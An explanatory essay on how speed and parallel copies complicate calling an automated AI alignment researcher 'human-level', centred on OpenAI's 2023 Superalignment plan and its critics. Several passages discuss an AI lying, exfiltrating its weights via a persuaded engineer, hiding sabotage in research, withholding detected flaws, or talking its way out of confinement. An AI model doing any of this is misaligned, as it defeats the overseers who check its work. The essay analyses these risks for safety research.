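# Speed, parallel copies and the meaning of "human-level" for an AI alignment researcher

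## What "human-level" can measure

In everyday use, "human-level" describes an AI that does intellectual work about as well as a person. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an AI at 20 times human speed, and each copy has the judgment of a good researcher. No copy has better ideas than the researcher would have had, but each does a year's thinking in about 18 days, and together they do 200,000 researcher-years of work per calendar year. People will call this system human-level if they judge it by one copy's papers, but may well call it superhuman if they judge it by how fast the whole field moves.

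The choice of word matters in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Some developers and theorists favour bootstrapping, which means aligning a modest AI first and then using it to help align stronger ones. OpenAI's 2023 plan for a human-level alignment researcher is a well-known example. Bootstrapping appeals partly because people can check the work of an assistant no cleverer than they are. That reassurance concerns the judgment of a single copy, but bootstrapping is useful because many copies can run fast.

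An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own task and memory. Per-instance capability is how difficult the work one copy can do is and how good its judgment and ideas are, regardless of speed. Serial speed is how fast one instance completes steps that must happen in order, relative to a person. Parallel copies are instances that work at the same time on separate parts of a problem or on rival approaches. Aggregate output is what all the copies together produce in a given period of calendar time. In the example, per-instance capability is at the human level and serial speed is 20 times a person's, but nobody can state the aggregate output without knowing how well the work divides.

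Economists who model AI research make a similar distinction. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats efficiency gains as a kind of population growth, since they let the same hardware run more automated researchers. In that model, capability gains raise the limit on what research can achieve but add no labour.

The example's 10,000 copies are a modest guess. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI systems reached expert level at research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The estimate combines copies and speed into one number, which is convenient for forecasting but unhelpful for understanding what a single copy is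 like.

"Human-level" has further ambiguities, which Katja Grace (2014) raised in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, the opening post of an online course on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. She asked which or how many people the machine must match, at which tasks, and at what price. She also pointed out that a machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill would in practice be far better at many of them, so the first "human-level" machine might look very superhuman. Speed and copying raise the same difficulty even for a machine whose skills exactly match a person's.

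### Bostrom's three forms

The third chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways in which a mind could greatly exceed ours. One is speed superintelligence, which can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reprints Bostrom's simplest example, a whole brain emulation (a working software copy of a human brain) on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To it, the outside world would seem almost to stop, and a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet.

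Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Existing cognitive systems include companies, universities and scientific fields as well as individual people. He illustrates the idea with MegaEarth, an imagined planet with about a million times Earth's population. If one in every 10 billion people is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at the same time.

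A quality superintelligence is a mind that is qualitatively much cleverer than a human. *Superintelligence 5*, Grace's (2014) summary of the chapter, describes it as able to carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, and compares the difference to the gap between people and other animals. *Quality superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Pablo and Leo based on the same pages, adds that it must think at least as fast as a typical human, which excludes a very wise machine that takes a century over each answer.

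The 10,000-copy system is not a quality superintelligence, because each copy has only the judgment of a good researcher. It has some claim to being a speed superintelligence, since Bostrom doesn't put a number on "much faster", but its 20-fold speedup is far below the 10,000-fold speedup in his example. It probably isn't a collective superintelligence either. Ten thousand researchers is the size of a large institution, so the system would have to rely mainly on speed to outperform every existing one, and if it only did alignment research it would be too narrow anyway. So "superintelligent", in Bostrom's sense, may be the wrong word for this system, and "human-level" also describes it badly.

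A participant in the discussion of Bostrom's next chapter, under *Superintelligence 6* (2014), gave a reason to expect systems of this sort to be common. If an AI reaches human level purely by improving in quality, they argued, it will be superintelligent at once, because it already has the other advantages of a machine. That order of events seems right if judgment is the last ability to arrive. How far the system then exceeds human level depends on how much its speed and numbers add, which the participant didn't address.

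A participant in the same reading group objected to Bostrom's bar for collectives. Present-day humanity outperforms any individual, so by the ordinary definition (greatly exceeding human cognitive performance in nearly all domains) it should already count as a superintelligence. Bostrom avoids this by measuring collectives against those of the early twenty-first century, and accepts that today's humanity might approach superintelligence relative to a Pleistocene baseline. The objector found it odd that the threshold should depend on the kind of entity and the date. If something special happens when an AI reaches a certain level, the objector would expect something similar when an organisation reaches it. Another participant replied that Bostrom cares mainly about a system outside humanity that could outperform all of humanity, and that his definitions are rough ways of identifying one.

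The evidence on human groups shows that adding people works unevenly, but it does not settle which baseline to use. The survey *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects experiments in which groups mostly beat individuals. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four did much better than individuals on the problems that anyone could solve, and members often caught one another's wrong suggestions. In a 1952 study by Taylor and Faust, groups beat individuals at twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs. These studies tested small groups on small puzzles, not organizations the size of a large laboratory.

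A commenter on the survey argued that even corporations are not superintelligences, because outsiders can often see their mistakes. For example, a company's share price may jump when it fires a chief executive whom investors had long thought was bad. The reply was that this kind of efficiency is relative, and that a group can be far more efficient than one person but still less efficient than a market.

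Bostrom also distinguishes what a system can do itself (its direct reach) from what it can bring about (its indirect reach). In Grace's summary, the three forms differ in direct reach, because each suits different tasks, but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. A bootstrapping plan relies on indirect reach, since copies with human judgment help to produce a successor with better judgment. Equal indirect reach implies nothing about how long this process would take or whether it would be safe, and whether speed can be turned into quality at all is also disputed.

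### What copies add

The usual way to put a number on a workforce of copies is

effective labour = s × N^λ

where s is serial speed, N is the number of copies and λ (lambda) is the parallelization exponent, which expresses how much N workers add when they partly duplicate or wait for one another. One person at ordinary speed counts as 1. Suppose 100 copies run at twice human speed and λ is 0.5. Then 100^0.5 is 10, and effective labour is 2 × 10 = 20. The hundred copies move the work along as fast as one person thinking 20 times faster than normal. If λ were 1, with no duplication and no waiting, the answer would be 200.

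For the system of 10,000 copies at 20 times human speed, almost everything depends on λ:

| λ | N^λ | Effective labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.7 | about 630 | about 12,600 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 0.4 | about 40 | about 800 |
| 0.2 | about 6 | about 130 |

Nobody has measured λ well, and forecasters have used values across most of this range. Some leave it out, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster. It called this a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour (30 × 30). With λ = 0.5, the increase would be about 164-fold. A comment under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) used 0.4, about the harshest penalty the commenter had heard of. The commenter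 believed it came from studies of software engineering. At that value, 50 times as many workers produce only about a fivefold gain in speed.

A single λ for all team sizes is probably wrong. An exponent of 0.4 would make a thousand average researchers worth one average researcher at 16 times normal speed, which is hard to believe of a real company. It would also make them worth a hundred average researchers at 2.5 times normal speed, which is easier to accept. The *Slow corporations* essay lets the exponent fall with size, from 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees to 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a growing population of AI researchers could see a similar fall because the first researchers take the easily divided tasks and leave those that are harder to divide for later arrivals.

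The formula also implies that enough copies could make progress arbitrarily fast. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, thinks this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" for dividing and recombining their work. At any given moment, this technology limits how much useful effort extra researchers can add, though better tools raise the limit.

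History offers a tempting shortcut to λ, and a poor one. Under Grace's post the commenter Phil Goetz reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. Read literally, that puts λ near zero. Others answered that the easy discoveries had gone, and one doubted that science cut back to its size in the 1700s would keep today's pace. The equation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows why the figures cannot decide between them:

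growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. λ represents the effect of crowding, and β represents the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. S and A rose together over two centuries, so a fall in output per scientist could come from crowding or from new ideas becoming harder to find. Trammell would instead give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, and see at what size the extra agents begin to duplicate work.

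*AgentRxiv* (2025) reports a small trial of this kind, in which three automated laboratories working in parallel reached higher accuracy sooner than one working alone. The three cost about $280, compared with $92 for the one, and they sometimes ran experiments on similar ideas before they could see one another's results. Three laboratories are too few to estimate an exponent, but the trial did trade money for calendar time, as the formula describes.

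### Work that does not speed up

Extra labour helps only with the part of a project that labour can hurry. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for machines with several processors, gives the overall gain when a share p of the work goes k times faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a team spends half its time writing code and half waiting for training runs, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. Then p is 0.5, k is 10, and the speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Infinitely fast coding would raise it only to 2. If waiting took a tenth of the original time, the limit would be 10 however much labour was added, so the 2,000 in the middle row of the table would fall to just under that.

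The researchers Forethought interviewed expected such a limit and named computing power for experiments as the likely bottleneck. Chan and colleagues add that training runs can take three months or more. Both points concern research on making AI more capable. In alignment research, the share of time spent waiting could be larger or smaller, depending on how much of the work needs large experiments rather than theory.

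Amdahl's law assumes a fixed set of tasks, but researchers with cheap labour would change the tasks, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2026) makes the effect of AI depend on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law includes the first two and assumes the strongest possible bottleneck, where extra work on the fast tasks cannot replace any work on the slow ones. We could also count the same obstacle twice, because some forecasters' values of λ already include a penalty for scarce computing power.

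### One fast mind or many

Grace argued that a collective, unlike a comparable fast mind, needs a task that breaks into parts. It also usually has more communication overhead and cannot finish any single part as quickly. For example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. She concluded that a comparable fast mind can do anything a collective can, at least as well.

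The labour formula supports her claim whenever λ is below 1. At λ = 0.5, running 20 times as fast multiplies effective labour by 20, while running 20 times as many copies multiplies it by about 4.5. A company would need 4 million equally good people working at ordinary speed to match the 10,000 fast copies at that exponent. Reporting the number of copies without their speed therefore leaves out a large part of what the system can do.

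Machines may be able to communicate with less effort than people. Trammell notes that new instances can start with identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the same context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects a large one-time gain from this, which would narrow Grace's gap without closing it.

Grace saw one possible exception to her rule. Groups often include people with different knowledge and approaches, so they may think more productively than one person could. She doubted that this was an advantage of groups as such, since a single fast system could try different approaches one after another. That requires a system that can really change its approach, and parallel copies of one model also struggle to vary theirs. Trammell writes that copies of a current model would tend to make the same mistakes even if each were as clever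 as Einstein. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with Einstein and Bohr working on it than with a hundred Einsteins. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones through fine-tuning and continual learning, but he considers the sameness of today's copies a severe limitation.

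## OpenAI's 2023 plan for a human-level alignment researcher

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, that would try to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead it. The team would have 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, and four years to solve the core technical problems.

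OpenAI's main alignment method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI expected that they would not be able to do so for systems much smarter than themselves, and said it had no solution.

The team planned to first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work and align superintelligence step by step.

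Most of the technical detail concerned the automated researcher. To train it, the team would use AI assistants to help people judge work that is hard to judge unaided, an approach known as scalable oversight. The team would also study how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't. To validate the result, it would automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious processes inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them. OpenAI described the scaling stage in one sentence and did not specify how many copies would run or how fast.

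### The minimal viable product

Leike had proposed the idea before the team existed. In March 2022, he described "a minimal viable product for alignment" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The phrase comes from software start-ups, where it means the simplest version of a product that is already useful to somebody. Leike meant an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He thought that a permanent solution might be beyond human researchers, but that they might still be able to build an assistant that could help find one.

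Leike did not think the assistant had to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines can work much faster than people and try more things in parallel. He thought the field had more good ideas than people to pursue them, so an automated researcher would let an organisation make progress by spending money on computing power.

He also relied on the claim that judging an idea is often easier than coming up with one. He asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future model would look like, or the best of a million. But someone has to pick the best one, and at a minute per idea, one person would need about eight working years to read a million. A team could benefit from that many ideas only if AI systems did most of the sifting, and the team would then need a reason to trust their choice.

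Leike admitted from the start that a system that could do empirical alignment research could probably also make AI more capable, because most of the daily work is similar. He argued that the work of making AI more capable would be automated anyway.

### What Leike meant by "human-level"

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan asked what a human-level alignment researcher would be like. Leike expected to hand over one kind of task after another, rather than replace employees one at a time, while people concentrated on the remaining tasks. The system's skills would be uneven, like those of 2023 models, which translated well and knew many facts but were bad at arithmetic.

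He wanted 99% or 99.9% of the tasks automated, because research output could then rise 10, 100 or 1,000 times. Amdahl's law limits the increase to 100 times if people still do 1% of the work, and to 1,000 times if they do 0.1%.

When Filan asked how much the qualifier "human-level" mattered, Leike turned to the risk of running the system on alignment research. He worried about a model that could lie consistently or copy its own weights out of the company, perhaps by persuading an engineer to help, but not about one that just knew a lot of facts. He proposed measuring the dangerous skills and comparing them with the model's usefulness for research. So the plan allowed for a system that was superhuman at many things, as long as the system gained the useful skills before the dangerous ones.

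Filan doubted that they would. He said a good alignment researcher has to be creative, plan towards a goal and think very well about how AI systems go wrong, and that combination already sounds dangerous. Leike said the order in which skills arrive is an empirical question. He added that the system wouldn't need long-term goals, because people could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after reading a paper, and combine the results. Filan replied that choosing the next experiment well requires thinking about the whole project. Leike agreed, but thought that describing the broader aim in the prompt would be enough, and that people could reward each suggestion on its merits instead of waiting years to see how the project turned out. He said this might produce a weaker researcher than other training methods would, but he could accept that because the system would not have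 to compete in a market.

Leike was much more ambitious about quantity. He thought it reasonably likely that AI capabilities would at some point improve very quickly, and that a good way to keep up would be to have automated researchers do "thousands of years of equivalent work" every week. The human team had about 20 members and would probably never exceed 100, but it would work alongside "millions of virtual people".

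These figures are roughly compatible, but only if the work divides well. Doing a thousand years of work in a week would take 52,000 people at ordinary speed, if none of them duplicated another's work or had to wait for it. On the same assumption, a million copies at human speed would do about 19,000 years of work in a week. If the parallelization exponent is 0.5, however, a million copies would do only as much as 1,000 researchers, and they would have to run at 52 times human speed to do a thousand years of work in a week.

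The human share of the work is a tighter limit. Stephen McAleese, who assessed the plan after hearing the interview, calculated that a single researcher would have to hand over about 99.998% of the work to get a thousand years' worth done in a week. For a team of 30, the figure is about 99.94%, which is close to what Leike had in mind. Each team member would then be responsible for the output of about 1,700 researchers.

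### Human-level copies or human-level output

"Human-level" could describe each copy or the whole system. If it describes each copy, one instance has about the judgment of a human researcher, and all the instances together produce far more than any human could. If it describes the whole system, the system does about as much research as one person, by whatever means. One participant in the online debate about the plan asked which meaning people intended, and worried that they often intended both at once.

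Leike clearly meant "human-level" to describe each copy of the system, not the combined output of all copies. He told Filan that the aim was to solve alignment for something "as smart as you, and then you run that a lot". The schedule also makes sense only on this reading. He hoped to have the automated researcher mostly finished after three years, which left it about a year to solve the rest of the problem. A system with the total output of one person would have added only one researcher's work to that of a team of 20.

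Leike gave the modest target as one of his main reasons for optimism, along with the claim that evaluating research is easier than doing it. Peer review, for example, takes much less effort than the research under review. Both are good reasons to think that a person could supervise one copy, or a system that produced about as much as one copy, but weaker reasons to think that 30 people could supervise a million copies.

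McAleese's assessment contains the numbers for a rough test. He supposed that a paper takes 100 hours to write and one hour to read and evaluate. With a 40-hour week, and with every copy writing papers at human speed without duplicating another's work, the reading grows like this:

| Human-level copies | Years of work per week | Papers per week | Full-time readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.02 | 0.4 | about 0.01 |
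| 3,000 | about 58 | 1,200 | 30 |
| 52,000 | 1,000 | 20,800 | 520 |
| 1,000,000 | about 19,000 | 400,000 | 10,000 |

A team of 30 could read everything that 3,000 copies wrote. That would be an enormous gain for alignment research, and the team might do well to use no more copies than that. If the copies produced a thousand years of research a week, the same team could read about 6% of the papers, even if its members did nothing else. An hour per paper also seems optimistic when the author may be trying to mislead the reader.

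Leike acknowledged that with millions of virtual researchers, people could not look at all the work and give detailed feedback, and would miss important bugs. He suggested that they could still check each piece with some small probability. Random checks are good at finding common faults. If 100 of the 20,800 papers contained sabotage that a reader would recognise, a team reading a random 6% of all the papers would almost certainly catch at least one. If only one paper did, the team would miss it about 94% of the time, and that one might be enough to do harm if it describes how to train the next model.

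That is why scalable oversight is so important to the plan. In Leike's simplest example, one model writes code, another critiques it, and a person who would never have found the bug can confirm it once the critic points it out. Filan worried that people might accidentally train critics whose criticisms merely sounded good, then use those critics to train others that sounded even better. Leike accepted the concern and proposed a way to measure the problem. Researchers would plant subtle flaws in good work and train a model to distinguish the flawed version from the original. They would then compare how often it could tell them apart with how often it mentioned the flaw when asked for a critique. A large gap would mean the model could detect problems it wasn't reporting.

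This is a sensible test, and it doesn't require anyone to know the answer to an open research question. But a plan that relies on it depends less on the original reassurance that each AI researcher is no cleverer than its human supervisors. As the team runs more copies, AI systems have to do more of the checking, and that reassurance helps less.

Leike described superintelligence as a system vastly smarter than humans that might also run much faster, work heavily in parallel and collaborate with many copies of itself. The automated researcher could have all of these traits except being vastly smarter, so the difference between the two could rest on judgment alone.

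### "Already an AGI"

The best-known criticism at the time concerned what a single copy could do. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz praised the commitment of money and people but was deeply sceptical of the plan. He argued that a human-level alignment researcher is already an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work), because alignment requires so much general skill and knowledge that nobody can isolate it as a narrow, safe speciality. He added that the same system would also be a human-level capabilities researcher, able to make AI more powerful. He asked why OpenAI should expect to be able to align this AGI if its plan begins with building one.

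He also thought human level was a narrow target. A system below it would be little use, and a system above it might be impossible to align, which people might not notice in time. He wasn't sure a human level existed at all, since machines have such different strengths from people. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, asked Leike how he would ensure that the system was human-level and no more.

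Leike replied to Mowshowitz in a comment under the essay. He wrote that models were passing through the human range fairly slowly and that GPT-4 was perhaps at the level of a well-read undergraduate. He expected a period in which models would be very useful for alignment research, if they were sufficiently aligned. His team's job was to be ready for that period, and it would not work on making the models capable enough because others would do that regardless.

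This answer is reasonable for the quality of one copy, which may well improve slowly enough for a developer to measure it and stop. Total output can change much more abruptly, because a developer with a trained model can start as many copies as its chips allow. Even a developer that stopped exactly at human-level judgment could have thousands of researchers' worth of output within days. Leahy's "no more" is achievable for each copy, but applying it to total output would defeat the plan's purpose.

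Running many copies also makes the point about capabilities more serious, since their owner can assign them to either alignment or capabilities research. Leike himself said in the interview that a system good enough for alignment research could probably also improve its own capabilities. One of his answers was that large training runs take months, during which the developer can use the existing system for alignment. At a thousand years of work a week, a three-month run would allow 13,000 years of work on aligning the successor. This argument is strong if the work is mostly thinking, but much weaker if the work has to wait for experiments on the successor itself.

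His main answer was that the alignment community was much smaller than the capabilities community, so equal help for both would benefit alignment more. Suppose that 300 people work on alignment and 30,000 on capabilities, and that each side gains 30,000 automated researchers. The alignment workforce then grows about a hundredfold, while the capabilities workforce doubles. The argument is sound if both sides get equal help, but that depends on who gets the chips. OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and Mowshowitz noted that this was different from 20% of what it would have later. If the company's supply grew fivefold, the promised amount would be 4% of the total. Leike told Filan that he expected to get more if the team had a good use for it.

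Mowshowitz also objected to using system A to align B, B to align C and C to align D, because he expected errors to accumulate as in a game of telephone. Leike answered that the chain need not work that way. If a model trained with RLHF suggests an improvement to RLHF, people can apply the improved method to a new model, which inherits the idea but not the old model's flaws. He compared this to the development of compilers, which translate programming languages into machine code. Programmers wrote a minimal first compiler by hand and used it to build better ones.

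The reply works for an idea that people can understand and check, which is more likely if its author has human-level judgment. At a thousand years of work a week, though, people would depend on AI systems to choose which ideas to show them, and flaws could pass down the chain through that choice. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later developed a version of the plan in which each generation helps to align the next.)

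Leike also argued that people only needed to align "a thing about as smart as us". If the smartest humans could solve the hard problem of aligning something much smarter than themselves, an AI as smart as they are should be able to solve it too. If they couldn't, no plan that relied on human researchers would succeed either. I think the gap in this argument is the word "thing", because the whole system has to be safe, and a system of a million such minds is more than any one of them.

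### Hiring one researcher or running a million

Mikhail Samin, another critic, based his objection on total output in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, a reply to an optimistic essay about controlling AI. He argued that aligning superhuman systems takes a certain amount of very hard human thinking. He counted a system as superhuman if it could do that much thinking in a short time, and he expected making it safe to be as hard as the original problem. He put the threshold near human level because, as he explained in a footnote, running a model is cheaper than training it, so a developer with one human-level system can immediately run many copies. Together they could be capable enough to solve alignment fairly quickly, or to kill everyone. He thought copies of a subhuman system would not reach that capability together.

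Samin raised a similar objection with McAleese, arguing that one human-level researcher at human speed might be safe to run even if nobody understood how it worked, but that a great many running at many times human speed would not be. McAleese replied that running more copies of an AI doesn't increase its capabilities much, because the copies do more work but not much better work. OpenAI made GPT-4 by training a new model rather than running copies of GPT-3 together, and he considered GPT-4 more capable and more dangerous than ten copies of GPT-3. He added that companies achieve more than individuals without being superintelligent, and that if several AIs could do a task in place of one very capable AI, that would probably be safer.

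Samin answered that anyone who needs one human-level researcher can hire one. He argued that anyone who runs many more has to explain why the whole system is aligned, which doesn't follow from its parts being harmless. In his computer security example, one human-level system might find an important unknown software vulnerability every couple of months, while thousands of faster ones could find thousands of vulnerabilities and break into almost everything.

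McAleese is probably right about quality, at least for copies that merely work side by side. But his comparison with GPT-3 involves ten copies, and the plan involved millions. Some harm also doesn't require better ideas. A copy that finds one vulnerability every two months at human speed would find 60 a year at ten times that speed, and 1,000 such copies would find 60,000 if they never duplicated one another's work. With a parallelization exponent of 0.5, they would still find about 1,900, although none would be more skilled than a hacker who finds six a year. Samin's example works well because searching code is easy to divide among copies. A task that depended on one very difficult insight would favour McAleese's view.

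If McAleese is right that copies yield more work but not much better work, they can solve superintelligence alignment only if a lot of human-quality work is enough. Leike's plan, which McAleese was assessing, allows for this because the first researchers need to align only a somewhat better successor. But if even that step needs an idea that no human-level researcher would have, running more copies may not help.

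Samin's position also has a weakness. He counts a system as superhuman if it does enough hard work quickly enough, a standard that a large research institute might meet. That is a fair use of the word for total output, but it doesn't establish that the system can outwit its supervisors, which was the original reason for fearing a superhuman AI. A commenter on his essay complained that he had made the conclusion true by definition, since any useful step towards alignment would count as being as hard as the whole. The commenter pointed out that mathematicians prove difficult theorems using easier lemmas, and that a narrow system that only proved theorems might help with alignment without being dangerous.

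Samin replied that such a system could assist with the mathematics but couldn't do the hardest thinking. He also made the stronger claim that, above some number of hours of difficult thinking, people would need to do at least that many hours of it themselves to build a system that could safely do the same amount within, say, 20 years. Another commenter called this overconfident, because reviewing research often takes less time than producing it. By McAleese's figures, it takes a hundredth of the time. This refutes the claim for work that people can reliably check in an hour, but Samin was concerned with work that they can't check that quickly and reliably.

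Samin's remark about hiring would defeat the plan if "human-level" described the combined output of all the copies, but Leike never read the term that way. If it describes each copy, the remark is easy to answer, because no company can hire a million alignment researchers. OpenAI would still have to show that a million copies were safe together, and the fact that each was only human-level would be a small part of that argument.

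Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue working on automated alignment research. OpenAI kept its goal of automating research but widened it from alignment to AI research in general, with an "automated research intern" as an early milestone.

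## Whether speed or numbers can replace better judgment

McAleese argued that more copies of an AI yield more work but not much better work. This is one side of an older dispute about whether speed or numbers can make up for what a mind lacks in judgment. The best-known thought experiment in that dispute concerns a dog.

### Vinge's fast dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued against the engineer Eric Drexler's suggestion that people could confine superhuman machines, or bind them with rules, and then use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge argued that over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely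 come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He called this kind of superintelligence, a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, "weak superhumanity".

Vinge thought "strong superhumanity" would be more than a faster human mind. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog would ever produce a single human insight. He expected his readers to say no. If they are right, speed isn't what separates dogs from people. And if some possible mind is as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, speeding up a human mind won't match it either.

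The argument depends mostly on the second "if", which Vinge supported with an analogy rather than evidence. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the analogy with him on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. Vinge also allowed an exception, writing that a dog's mind might do better if somebody cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. A bootstrapping plan depends on that exception, which is a case of Bostrom's indirect reach.

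Vinge's essay gives little reason to think that a fast mind with ordinary judgment will be easy to contain. His prisoner escapes by using human ideas and a lot of time to think. An AI researcher running at 20 times human speed has a much smaller advantage than the prisoner, but a team that reviews its work once a week still gives it the equivalent of 20 weeks to think between reviews. Vinge didn't expect rules to solve the problem, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and competition would favour unrestricted machines. Leike intended his AI researcher to be free of that competition.

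Vinge also thought that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. After a few thousand years, he wrote, a mind that stays at the same capacity looks more like a repeating tape loop than a person. Two thousand years of thinking would take less than a day at a million times human speed but a century at 20 times, so a modest speedup would not reach this limit soon.

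### A year in a day

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern asked what a person could do with extra time alone. The chamber, from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z*, lets two people spend a year inside while one day passes outside. Gwern could think of surprisingly few uses for this 365-fold speedup.

Most of the problems come from isolation. The occupants have only what they brought with them, so a dead hard drive or a missing document can hold up a project for the rest of the year. Nobody outside can tell them that their approach is crazy or that another field solved the problem long ago, so a researcher can easily waste a month on a dead end. The occupants also age. Someone could earn a dozen doctorates in a few weeks of outside time, but would spend the best years of their life doing it.

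Amdahl's law says that speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole only as far as the remaining parts allow. Gwern imagined a chamber in which a year passes during one day outside. If Google put its Android programmers in it for a year, they would return the next day with a huge pile of new code, but other people would still have to test, review and ship it to customers. Gwern expected the chamber to suit competitive, self-contained work, such as a hedge fund's market research. Pure mathematicians might benefit too, though their field is rarely competitive enough to justify the price.

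A human mind running on a computer would escape most of these limits. It could send messages, though at 365 times human speed, a web page that loads in one second would seem to take over six minutes. It could work on something else while it waited, or slow itself down. It would not age or need a stockpile of food, and its owner could alter it in ways no one can alter a person. Gwern suspected that people who doubt the value of speed are picturing a mind stuck in the chamber.

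This is a good answer to anyone who thinks fast software would have nothing to do, but a weaker one to Vinge, because each of these advantages except alteration, which is Vinge's rewiring again, helps a mind use its time without making it smarter. Still, someone who had really earned twelve doctorates would probably have ideas that no specialist has. A mind that keeps learning gains knowledge over time, and that knowledge improves its judgment. An AI instance that starts every task from the same weights and forgets the last one benefits much less from extra years.

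### Anyone can compute anything

A more principled reply to Vinge starts from Alan Turing's 1936 description of computation as what a clerk can do with a pencil, paper and a fixed set of rules. A person can therefore carry out any computation that a machine can, given enough time and paper. If a superintelligence is a program, a person could run it by hand, but a dog could not. Perhaps this ability is the only threshold that matters, and no greater intelligence differs from us in the way we differ from dogs.

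The reply does weaken the analogy, because it shows that humans could in principle reach any computable result. But doing so can take absurdly long. Suppose a language model needs 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one word, and a clerk does one every ten seconds. The clerk would finish the first word after about 63,000 years. A clerk who worked a million times faster would need 23 days per word, and could produce the words without understanding them.

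Somebody must also know which computation to run. A patient clerk could in theory prove Fermat's last theorem by writing out every possible string of symbols and checking whether each is a valid proof. But an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10^130 strings of just 100 symbols, and the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Mathematicians succeed by trying very few of the possibilities, and knowing which ones to try is a large part of what "quality" means.

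Splitting the work among copies doesn't remove the difficulty. Alignment researchers have discussed an enormous tree of copies of one person, each of whom works for an hour, passes smaller questions down and sends an answer back up. One participant in an online debate doubted that a tree of people with median mathematical ability would ever prove Fermat's last theorem. Another answered that the tree could use an excellent person who had trained for the role. The first doubted that even copies of Euclid would succeed, because in some parts of modern mathematics reading the definitions would use up the hour. Both sides were relying on intuition, but the last point seems right. Some ideas require one mind to hold a great deal at once, and short-lived copies can't do that however many there are.

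### Buying strength at chess

Chess players have ratings, so in chess one can measure what extra thinking is worth. On the usual Elo scale, a player who is 100 points stronger than an opponent scores about 64% against them. Ken Thompson, who helped to build the chess machine Belle, recalled that in the early 1980s each doubling of computing power was worth about 100 points. Later programs show how the gain shrinks. In a test of Houdini 3, a program from 2013, successive doublings of the number of positions it examined per move gave these results:

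| Positions per move | Gain from the doubling (Elo) |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 1 million to 2 million | 93 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |

The eleven doublings of speed in the test added 1,920 points in total to the program's rating. The test gave no overall rating, but if the program's best was about 3,200, as a later writer guessed, then at its slowest it played at about 1,280, the level of a casual club player. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, was rated about 2,800 when IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997. If the guess is right, running the same program 2,000 times faster took it from mediocre play to well beyond any human, so in chess speed can make up for weaker judgment.

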